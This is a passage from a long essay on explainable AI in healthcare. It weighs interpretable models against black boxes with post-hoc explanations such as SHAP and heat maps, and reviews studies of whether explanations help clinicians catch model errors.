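Selbæk and Hammer also tested how much of a black box's accuracy they could recover from its explanations. For each fact, they averaged the SHAP credits of cases with similar values to get a curve, then added the curves together to make predictions. This rebuilt model had an AUC of 0.895, almost the same as that of the additive model they had fitted directly to the data.

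They attribute the remaining gap of about 0.02 to interactions between facts, which a sum of separate curves can't show. This weakens the case for paying extra for a black box and explaining it with SHAP curves, because the curves leave out the interactions that make it more accurate. A doctor who reads the curves learns about as much as she would from an additive model.

The hospital still gets the better predictions, so this is no objection for someone who puts accuracy first. It could also try to narrow the accuracy gap with an interpretable model. Rudin accepts that a black box is a useful benchmark during development, because comparing the two shows how much accuracy the interpretable model lacks. If an additive model falls short, the developer can add terms for interactions between pairs of variables and measure how much the gap narrows.

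### Many good models for the same data

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. For most datasets, many different models are almost equally accurate. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set of accurate models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

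Finite data are one reason so many models are almost equally good. If a model is wrong about 30% of the time, chance alone will typically move its measured error rate by about 1.5 percentage points in a test of 1,000 cases. So the test can't reliably distinguish it from models with error rates of 29% or 31%.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the Rashomon set as every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of a given type that belong to this set. If 50 of 1,000 possible small decision trees were accurate enough, the ratio would be 5%. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the set contains simpler models.

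*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that simpler models are more likely to do well when outcomes are partly random. If two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, a complicated model gains little from fine distinctions and may mistake chance for a pattern. The paper measured the Rashomon ratio, the share of models of a given type that perform nearly as well as the best one, on 19 datasets and found that it was higher for simpler types. A developer who suspects that outcomes are partly random therefore has reason to try a simpler model, even without knowing how random they are.

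*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states two conditions for the argument. The outcomes must be random enough to produce many good models, and the simpler type of model must be able to imitate the more complex type well enough. The second condition is harder to satisfy, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. For a new problem, a developer usually has to build the simple model to find out whether the second condition holds. Failing to build a good one proves little, because one may exist and still be hard to find, as Rudin admits.

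The two conditions help to explain the results. Reoffending and loan default involve a lot of chance, and the facts in the table, such as age and past offences, are already meaningful. Readable models lose little or no accuracy there, and the same seems to be true of many hospital tables. X-rays also involve uncertain outcomes, but no short list of rules about pixels can approximate a deep network, so the second condition fails and the loss of accuracy is large. For large tables with complicated interactions, the loss is somewhere in between. In the 1990s pneumonia project, logistic regression had an AUC 0.09 lower than neural networks did, which shows how much accuracy a readable model can lose, although logistic regression is much cruder than the additive models that came later.

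The argument also explains why imitating a black box is harder than replacing it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that a model fitted to real outcomes can differ from the black box and be just as accurate, because many models fit noisy outcomes about equally well. An explanation of the black box has to match that one model, so every difference is an error. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, the curves rebuilt from SHAP reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, yet they predicted the real outcomes nearly as well as the black boxes did.

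If many models are equally accurate, experts can choose among them for other reasons. Liyanage and Thayasivam adjusted the settings of their income model to reduce the difference between its predictions for men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, while the AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. Rudin sees this freedom to choose as an advantage of having many good models. But choosing between two equally accurate models can change who gets a loan or bail, so someone should have to justify the choice.

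### Whether patients could do better with a less accurate model

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that an interpretable model can be worth choosing even when it is less accurate. A model benefits patients only through what doctors do with it, and doctors may ignore one they don't understand. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. They are especially likely to do so if they are experts, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque.

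Some doctors also want help with something other than the final answer. In one study that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite, a pathologist wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of a tissue sample. The software did not have to be very accurate, because the pathologist would examine those areas anyway. A pathologist like this may care more about why the software marked an area than about its overall accuracy.

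A less accurate model could still help more patients if doctors act on its warnings more often. In a hypothetical group of 100 seriously ill patients whom doctors would send home without a model's help, a black box flags 80 and a readable model flags 70. If doctors act on 60% of the black box's warnings, they avoid sending 48 patients home. The readable model does better if they act on more than about 69% of its warnings, and at 80% they avoid sending 56 home.

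These percentages are invented, and the argument depends on them. The Copenhagen trial with emergency dispatchers showed that people can fail to benefit from a model's accuracy, but it did not show that they would pay more attention to a readable model. Doctors might follow a readable model more often when it is wrong, since its reasons may sound convincing. A hospital could respond to algorithm aversion by training its staff instead of buying a less accurate model.

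Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard claim only that a less accurate model may sometimes produce better outcomes, and they don't reject black boxes altogether. They use London's own phrase against him, writing that a preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a "lethal prejudice". This only partly answers London, because he asked for trials that measure patient outcomes, and such trials would detect the effect they describe. Their argument works better against a hospital that chooses between two models by comparing accuracy scores.

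### A comparison that would settle it

No general experiment can settle whether an interpretable model has to be less accurate, but a hospital or regulator could settle it for a particular decision. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) notes that any ranking of model types would depend on the data, the number of cases and facts, and the amount of tuning.

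One team would build the best black box it could and another the best readable model, both starting from the same raw records with the same time and money. Each team should be free to clean the data in its own way, because readable models helped most at that stage in Rudin's New York project. The organisers would then test both models on recent patients from hospitals whose data neither team had used.

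The test would need many cases. Suppose two models disagree about 100 patients out of 1,000, and the black box is right about 55 of them and the readable model about 45. The black box is one percentage point more accurate, but 100 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With 10,000 patients and a split of 550 to 450, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 500 times.

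*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends a complex model only if its advantage over a simpler one is both statistically significant and relevant in practice. It cites a finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, but even a small remaining difference can matter a great deal. Suppose a crude guess is wrong for 30% of patients and a complex model for 10%. A simple model with 90% of that improvement would be wrong for 12%, or two more patients in every hundred than the complex model.

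An overall score like AUC can hide such differences. In one of Liyanage and Thayasivam's tests on card fraud, the additive model missed 26 of 123 frauds. They then tuned it and started it from scores that an opaque neural network had helped to produce, which made it less readable. The AUC rose by less than 0.003, but missed frauds fell to 18 and false alarms fell from 10 to 3. For a critical decision, the teams should therefore report how many people each model would wrongly treat or send home at the threshold the hospital intends to use.

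If the models still differed in accuracy, the last step would be a trial in which some doctors used the black box, some used the readable model and some used neither. The trial would have to record what happened to the patients, because Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard expect patients to do at least as well with the less accurate model.

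## Do after-the-fact explanations describe what the model actually does?

Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some cases. She adds that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and that the people using it can't tell which ones.

This argument does not apply to an explanation that makes only a limited claim, as counterfactuals show. The statement "This model never rates anyone under 40 as high risk" can be true even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model.

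An after-the-fact explanation can mislead people about how a model works even if it matches the model's outputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the risk scores from COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the formula imitated the scores without showing how COMPAS calculated them.

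An after-the-fact explanation can be accurate but so incomplete that it is almost useless. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute, and they look essentially the same. Both may correctly mark the pixels that affected the network, but neither explains why it classified the photograph as a husky rather than a flute.

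### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They made a map from a trained network, replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, and made the map again. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map that describes the trained network's calculation ought to change. For example, the slopes of the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are w₁ and w₂, so an explanation based on slopes changes when those numbers change.

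The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 0 might have the label 7. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests. Most of the methods produced very similar maps of a 0 whether the network had been trained on correct or shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient maps described earlier, as one method whose maps did not depend on the network's parameters. Such a map can look convincing simply because it traces the edges in the image.

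*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images. A picture of a single digit contains little to highlight except the digit, so the paper used pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The original result is therefore a weaker reason to reject the method than it first seemed, but passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. The paper also points out that the correct map is generally unknown.

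Some researchers score explanations for quality, but the scoring methods need testing too. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six scoring methods rated the undamaged versions higher. The best method did so 98% of the time. Two others, which reward explanations for attributing the output mostly to a few inputs, rated the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. A supplier could therefore report a high quality score for a poor explanation.

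### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different explanations of the same output. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had encountered it in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) stresses that users who face this problem have little evidence about which explanation to trust, if any.

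Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. In the earlier example of a patient with two risk factors, SHAP and LIME gave factor A different amounts of credit, and each was correct by its own definition. But the doctor could not tell from either amount how far the risk would fall without A.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make the explanations less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because two methods can both leave out the same fact about the model.

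### Two models with the same credits

SHAP can also give identical explanations for models that behave very differently. The model in the earlier example rated factors A and B as far more dangerous together than apart. The table compares it with a second model, in which each factor adds the same amount of risk whether or not the patient has the other.

| Patient | Model with interaction | Model without interaction |
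|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 10% | 10% |
| A alone | 30% | 50% |
| B alone | 20% | 40% |
| Both factors | 80% | 80% |
| SHAP credits for a patient with both | A 40, B 30 | A 40, B 30 |

The credits in the model without interaction are easy to check:

φ(A) = ½ × (50 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 40) = 40

φ(B) = ½ × (40 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 50) = 30

A doctor who sees the starting risk of 10%, the credits and the final estimate of 80% can't tell which model the hospital has. Suppose the hospital admits anyone with a risk above 35%. A patient with A alone would go home under the model with interaction and stay in hospital under the other. If treatment removes A from a patient with both factors, her estimate falls to 20% under the model with interaction and 40% under the other, so she can go home only under the first.

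The doctor can conclude from the credits that A is the more dangerous factor on its own. Any model that has these credits and gives these estimates for patients with neither factor and with both must give an estimate exactly 10 points higher for A alone than for B alone. But the estimate for A alone could still be anything from 10% to 100%.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem extends to every feature attribution method with two properties. First, the credits must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's credit must depend only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

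The first property alone can cause mistakes. If a model uses only blood pressure and gives an average risk of 12%, a patient whose own estimate is also 12% must get a blood pressure credit of zero. Yet a slightly lower pressure might double her estimate, so the zero doesn't mean that blood pressure has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this kind of inference, taking credits near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the trial's estimate of how well the drug worked.

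Their theorem treats the use of an explanation as a test. A user looks at the credit and decides, for example, whether the output would change if the input changed slightly. If the model could be any of a moderately rich set, which ordinary neural networks easily provide, the test obeys this limit:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed minimum probability, whichever model the user has, of detecting that the model depends on an input. Specificity is the guaranteed minimum probability of correctly concluding that an input has no effect. A user who requires 90% sensitivity can be guaranteed no more than 10% specificity. She could do as well by ignoring the explanation and declaring a dependence at random 90% of the time. The proof uses two models that differ in exactly the way the user wants to test, but for which the explanation assigns the same credit to the input.

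This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the credits to predict what would happen when they changed one input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

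*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that crediting each input separately can fail even for very simple models if some inputs are correlated, and suggests giving credit to groups of inputs. This would help in the two-factor example, where reporting 20 points for A, 10 for B and 40 for having both would completely identify the model with interaction. But with 46 facts about each patient, there are 1,035 possible pairs, not counting groups of three.

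### Explanations that narrow the possibilities

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what any explanation of a single output, not just one that assigns credits, can reveal about a model. They start from the observation that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still be useless, as when a patient asks why the model rated her risk at 80% and the hospital replies "because the model's output was 80%".

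Their definition has three steps:

1. List all the models that the user considers possible, such as every decision tree with at most three questions in a row.
2. Keep those that give the observed output for this patient.
3. Of these, keep those that would also have produced the same explanation.

An explanation is informative if the set of models left after step 3 is less complex than the set left after step 2. Ruling out a few models is not enough. For example, a decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the slope is zero at a patient's exact values rules out the trees that jump at that point, but the user learns nothing useful about the rest.

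To measure complexity, Günther and colleagues use a standard quantity called Rademacher complexity. They draw n cases at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the model in the set that best matches these meaningless labels. The complexity is the average result over many draws:

R(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here F is the set of models, xᵢ is a case and σᵢ is its coin-toss label. A set that can match any labels places no limit on what the model might do with other patients. If the set can match random labels just as well after the explanation as before, the explanation was uninformative.

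The verdict depends heavily on the first step, as the table shows.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: the slope of the output for each input | any smooth function | the slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP: a credit for each input | a decision tree of any depth | the depth of the tree is limited |
| Anchor: a rule under which most cases get the same result | a decision tree of any depth | the depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
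| Counterfactual: a case that gets a different result | a decision tree of any depth, or any smooth function | the depth is limited, or no closer case gets a different result |

Gradients fail because a smooth function can have any slope at one point and then bend sharply. Even a model that is nearly a straight line may have tiny, steep ripples, and the gradient at a patient's exact values would then give the slope of a ripple instead of the slope of the line.

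SHAP's failure is more surprising because SHAP uses the model's outputs for many other patients. But its credits depend only on the average output and on cases that share at least one exact value with the patient, such as the same age. A tree of unlimited depth can put every other patient in its own tiny box, with any output, and still produce the required credits.

Günther and colleagues prove the same result for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. For an additive model, SHAP correctly reports how far each of the patient's values moves her estimate from the average. SHAP is still uninformative under the paper's demanding definition, because its credits don't limit the estimates for other patients. The curves could jump at any other values.

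Someone who only wants to know about her own case may not care how the model treats other cases. Günther and colleagues reply that the explanation methods themselves work by running the model on other cases, and that nobody can judge a method by looking at each explanation in isolation. Their reply is convincing for a doctor or an auditor who wants to learn how a model behaves, but less convincing for a patient who wants to check whether the hospital entered her age correctly.

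The results hold even when the supplier is honest and the program computes every explanation exactly. According to Günther and colleagues, collecting more explanations of the same kind does not help if each one is uninformative.

### Explanations that work on average

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that developers fit hospital models to real data, and that most of these models have some regularity that a worst-case proof about arbitrary models does not assume. The predictor study described earlier supports this reply, since curves built from many SHAP explanations reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs.

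An anchor can be a useful explanation and still fail the formal test. Suppose an anchor says that the model rates patients over 80 with low blood pressure as high risk, and this holds for 99.7% of them. Under Günther and colleagues' definition, this rule is uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth, because the exceptions could be any small group of these patients. But a doctor who expects a high rating for the next patient who arrives and fits the rule will be right 99.7% of the time.

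The poor results Bilodeau and colleagues found with real networks are compatible with this, because they asked a different question. Curves can describe how a model's outputs tend to vary across thousands of patients and still predict poorly how the output will respond to a small change in one patient's blood pressure. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions", which seems right. A developer can use a summary to look for an asthma-like error in the whole model, but a doctor deciding about one patient needs to know whether it holds for that patient. Bilodeau and colleagues warn that users generally can't know in advance whether a method will work for their task.

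### What a supplier would have to guarantee

Anyone who supplies an explanation can manipulate it, so a user needs more than the supplier's assurance that the method is good. Günther and colleagues identify two kinds of additional information that would make explanations informative.

The supplier could disclose a limit on the model itself. In the two-factor example, suppose the hospital knew that the factors' combined effect on the risk never differs from the sum of their separate effects by more than 10 points. Together with the SHAP credits, this would put the estimate for A alone between 45% and 55%, instead of between 10% and 100%. The hospital would then know that the model admits a patient with only A. For a neural network, the supplier might instead guarantee limits on how steep its slopes can be and how quickly they can change.

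Alternatively, the supplier could guarantee that the explanation holds over a whole region. An anchor would have to hold for every case that fits its rule. For a counterfactual, the supplier would have to prove that no smaller change alters the result, whereas current software usually just searches for a nearby case with a different result. For gradients, Günther and colleagues show that a guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly for cases close to the patient's is enough, provided the model's slopes are also limited.

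These guarantees would answer part of a recent objection. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanations change too easily between similar cases, and that a person who challenges one is only challenging an approximation of the model. This is true of the sum that LIME fits. But a rule without exceptions is a claim about the model itself, so a single patient who fits the rule but gets a different result would refute it.

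Such a claim is hard to prove. If a tester tries 1,000 random cases and finds no exception to a rule, the true share of exceptions could still easily be 0.3%. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly instead of relying on credits. In one of their examples, a tester would need to run an image model about 20,000 times to have a better than 90% chance of detecting that it responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. This is practical for a developer, but the calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

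Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods for explaining single outputs are suitable for high-risk uses. They mention the EU's AI Act, which gives some people a right to an explanation. They leave open whether additional guarantees could make the methods suitable or whether regulators should abandon them. Their paper only establishes whether an explanation contains any information, so a regulator would also have to decide how much is enough.

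They also conjecture that a model which allows useful explanations of all its outputs must already be simple. A model can be simple in this sense without being readable, so the conjecture gives Rudin less support than it might seem to. Günther and colleagues point to accurate image classifiers whose slopes change only slowly. No doctor could read the parameters of such a network, but its supplier could give her an explanation that also holds for similar images.

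## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

When a person makes the final decision, even an accurate explanation of what a model computes helps only if it leads that person to reject more of the model's wrong outputs or accept more of the right ones. All three views of explainability rely on that person's judgment, as do laws that require human oversight. Rudin expects people who can read a model to notice its faults, and defenders of post-hoc explanation expect doctors to weigh a model's advice better. Blackman and Veerapen, who would do without explanations, count on a clinician to make the decision.

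### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on a model when they follow a wrong output even though their own judgement would have been right. They under-rely on it when they reject a correct output and make a mistake of their own. Reducing one can easily increase the other. A doctor who ignored the model completely would never over-rely on it, but would under-rely on it whenever the model was right and the doctor was wrong.

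For a yes-or-no question, the accuracy of a person and a model together is

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of the model's outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs the person accepts, and r is the share of wrong outputs the person rejects. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor rejects half of its wrong outputs. She corrects five mistakes, so she improves on the model only if she rejects fewer than five of the 90 right outputs. If she rejects nine of them, the two together get 86 cases right, four fewer than the model alone. An explanation that only made her more suspicious could therefore do harm.

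Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured how often doctors ignored good advice and how often they followed bad advice. They asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, then showed them an AI's advice and let them reconsider. Dermatologists who were wrong at first switched after correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Those who were right at first kept their answer despite wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%). They therefore lost far more correct answers by ignoring good advice (1,245) than by following bad advice (82). Overall, the advice produced a net gain of 57 correct judgements in 5,352, or about 1%.

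Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that performs much better than they do. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%.

### Heat maps and a biased model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians spot bad advice. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and without help they were right 73% of the time. They also saw six cases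 with an AI prediction, three of them from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, received a heat map with each prediction.

The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them, so the maps added only 1.5 points. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps. Adding the maps reduced that loss by 2.3 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

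The heat maps did show the fault in the model that relied on age, by highlighting signs outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one such x-ray. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

The students who saw that a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow did much better, but they had an easier task. Ribeiro's team asked them whether they trusted the model. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and would also have had to work out that a coloured collarbone meant the model was using age. A sentence saying "this estimate depends mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better than a picture, though Jabbour's team did not test one.

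The experiment used written cases, so no real patient was at risk, and biased models supplied half the predictions. In a hospital, clinicians would have more to lose from a mistake, but they might also be less alert if the model was usually right.

### Mammograms and intensive care

Wrong advice can mislead experts badly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the very experienced. Training may not solve the problem, since Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors who had taken an AI literacy course. He treats such results as early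 signals because they come from small or simulated studies.

A second experiment on mammograms tested whether explanations reduce this effect. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, gave radiologists correct and incorrect suggestions with varying amounts of explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report that the experiment covered 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, and that neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on the incorrect suggestions. The experimenters had made these explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation algorithm cannot explain the result.

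One possible reason is that people don't use explanations as a check. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had doctors assess six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock intensive care unit. The doctors prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

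### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the errors. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) used a model's natural mistakes in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, to decide from 25 brain scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. The surgeons first judged each scan on their own. They could change their answer after seeing the model's, and again after seeing a heat map.

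| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surgeons alone | 82.5% |
| With the model's answer | 87.7% |
| With the answer and a heat map | 88.5% |
| Model alone | 88.0% |

Seeing the model's answer clearly helped surgeons, who got about one more scan in 25 right. Adding the heat map gained about one more in 125, which could easily be chance. Surgeons changed their minds only when they disagreed with the model, so their answers mostly moved towards the model's and their accuracy rose to roughly the model's own level. A hospital relying on surgeons to catch the model's mistakes would have gained almost nothing from them on this task.

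Jin and colleagues had compared 16 explanation methods and chosen the one that best matched the model's calculation, so poor faithfulness doesn't obviously explain the result. They attribute it to the maps giving no reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could help a surgeon recognise a wrong answer. The surgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each map agreed with their own judgement. One map for a correct answer averaged 3.1 and one for an incorrect answer averaged 4.1, so a sensible-looking map did not reliably indicate a right answer.

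The design may understate how much a map can help. Surgeons saw it only after they had considered the model's answer and had one chance to revise their own, so they may have been reluctant to change again. But Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes surgeons made after seeing the map were wrong.

### A simple model in full view

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people do better when they can read the model itself, without needing a heat map. In experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two facts or eight.

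People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. When the model was badly wrong about some unusual apartments, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This result counts against the claim that readability alone makes users better at overseeing a model. It is weaker evidence against Rudin's argument about development. The doctors and researchers who found the asthma error had expert knowledge and plenty of time to examine the whole model, and they could repair it before anyone used it. The participants were members of the public who had to price one apartment after another. A hospital could reasonably choose a readable model so that its engineers can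 find faults, but it shouldn't assume that a nurse using the model during a shift will find the ones they missed.

### What the reviews found

Ud Din and colleagues collected 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. The table gives the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Clearly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
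| They trusted the system more | 33 | 24 |
| They found the explanation useful | 22 | 20 |
| They made better decisions | 34 | 23 |
| They were safer from the model's errors | 6 | 2 |

The last row, which bears on the question about oversight, has the fewest studies and the worst results. Of the other four studies, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, ten clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. In the other, Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate.

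The figure of 23 out of 34 for better decisions is hard to interpret. Some of these studies compared clinicians who had a model and an explanation with clinicians who had neither, so the benefit may come from the model rather than the explanation. Of all 51 studies, 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of medical tasks in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. Of the 53 studies they found on explanations and displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better understanding and accuracy, while 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. These counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies reported both benefits and drawbacks.

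Many studies still measure what clinicians think of explanations rather than how they use them. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists said that three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt a system for staging lung cancer. But in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, the type of output radiologists received made no significant difference to their assessments of lung nodules. Seeing the AI's recommendations mostly made them more confident.

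In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between liking an explanation and benefiting from it. They had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with the help of a conversational AI that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted and liked the highlighted text most, but their accuracy was about the same with every format. The task left little room for improvement, though, because the doctors were right 95.5% of the time even when the AI was less reliable.

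### Good advice with bad reasons

The quality of an explanation can matter even when the advice stays the same. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) worked with a neural network that recommends insulin doses. They built an explanation method related to SHAP that measures the influence of pairs of factors as well as single ones, and had specialists correct it whenever its explanations contradicted medical knowledge.

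Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 past patients. On average, their doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 units when they saw the network's recommendation, and 0.89 units when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was too small to rule out chance. Their confidence rose more reliably, from 7.2 to 7.8 and then 8.5 out of 10.

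In ten further cases, He and colleagues kept the network's recommendations but secretly scrambled the explanations, so that factors appeared with the wrong effects. The benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for junior doctors. This is weak evidence, because the study included so few doctors and cases. The measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who became less sure after noticing that the explanation was wrong would score as benefiting less, even if she chose the right dose. But if the finding holds up, adding unreliable explanations to a reliable model may leave a hospital worse off than adding none.

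### When checking is cheaper than starting again

A person who receives a model's answer can accept it, check it using the explanation, or redo the task. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than redoing the task and is likely to reveal an error. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. When a maze was hard, an explanation that was easy to follow reduced over-reliance, because tracing a proposed route takes much less work than finding one.

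This helps explain the most favourable result for heat maps, which comes from Julian Senoner and colleagues' *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Radiologists who looked for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the model's output alone, and factory workers who inspected electronic products gained 7.7 points. As Hatherley and colleagues point out, these experts became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In both tasks, the map marks a spot, and the expert can see whether there is a lesion or a defect there. The neurosurgeons could not check the model this way, because they had presumably already found the tumour, and a patch of colour over it did not show its grade.

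Even an accurate map helps people catch false alarms more than missed cases. A radiologist can check a reported lesion by inspecting the highlighted area, but to check a report of a healthy lung, she has to repeat the full search that the model was supposed to spare her.

Written reasons can also make checking easy. When the sepsis alarm described earlier shows a breathing rate of 28, the nurse can count the patient's breaths herself. A credit of 12 points for "breathing rate" would be harder to check, because nothing at the bedside corresponds to it.

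Another approach is to make people think before they agree with the model. Ud Din and colleagues describe two small studies by Federico Cabitza's group, the only two of the six studies on safety with clearly positive results. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a marked-up image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, which made them better at judging when to trust the system. Ud Din and colleagues think these methods work because clinicians have to compare alternatives. This is plausible, but the samples are tiny. Results from a larger study of 118 people also favoured counterfactual images over LIME, though the participants were not medical experts.

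### Experience and time

Explanations usually have more potential to help or harm less experienced clinicians. In the insulin study, the full system significantly improved the doses chosen by junior doctors but hardly changed those chosen by senior doctors. The scrambled explanations also harmed junior doctors most. They know less about what a sensible explanation should contain, so they are less able to reject a bad one. The more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, which protects them from its mistakes but also deprives them of its help. A single explanation screen may therefore suit neither group.

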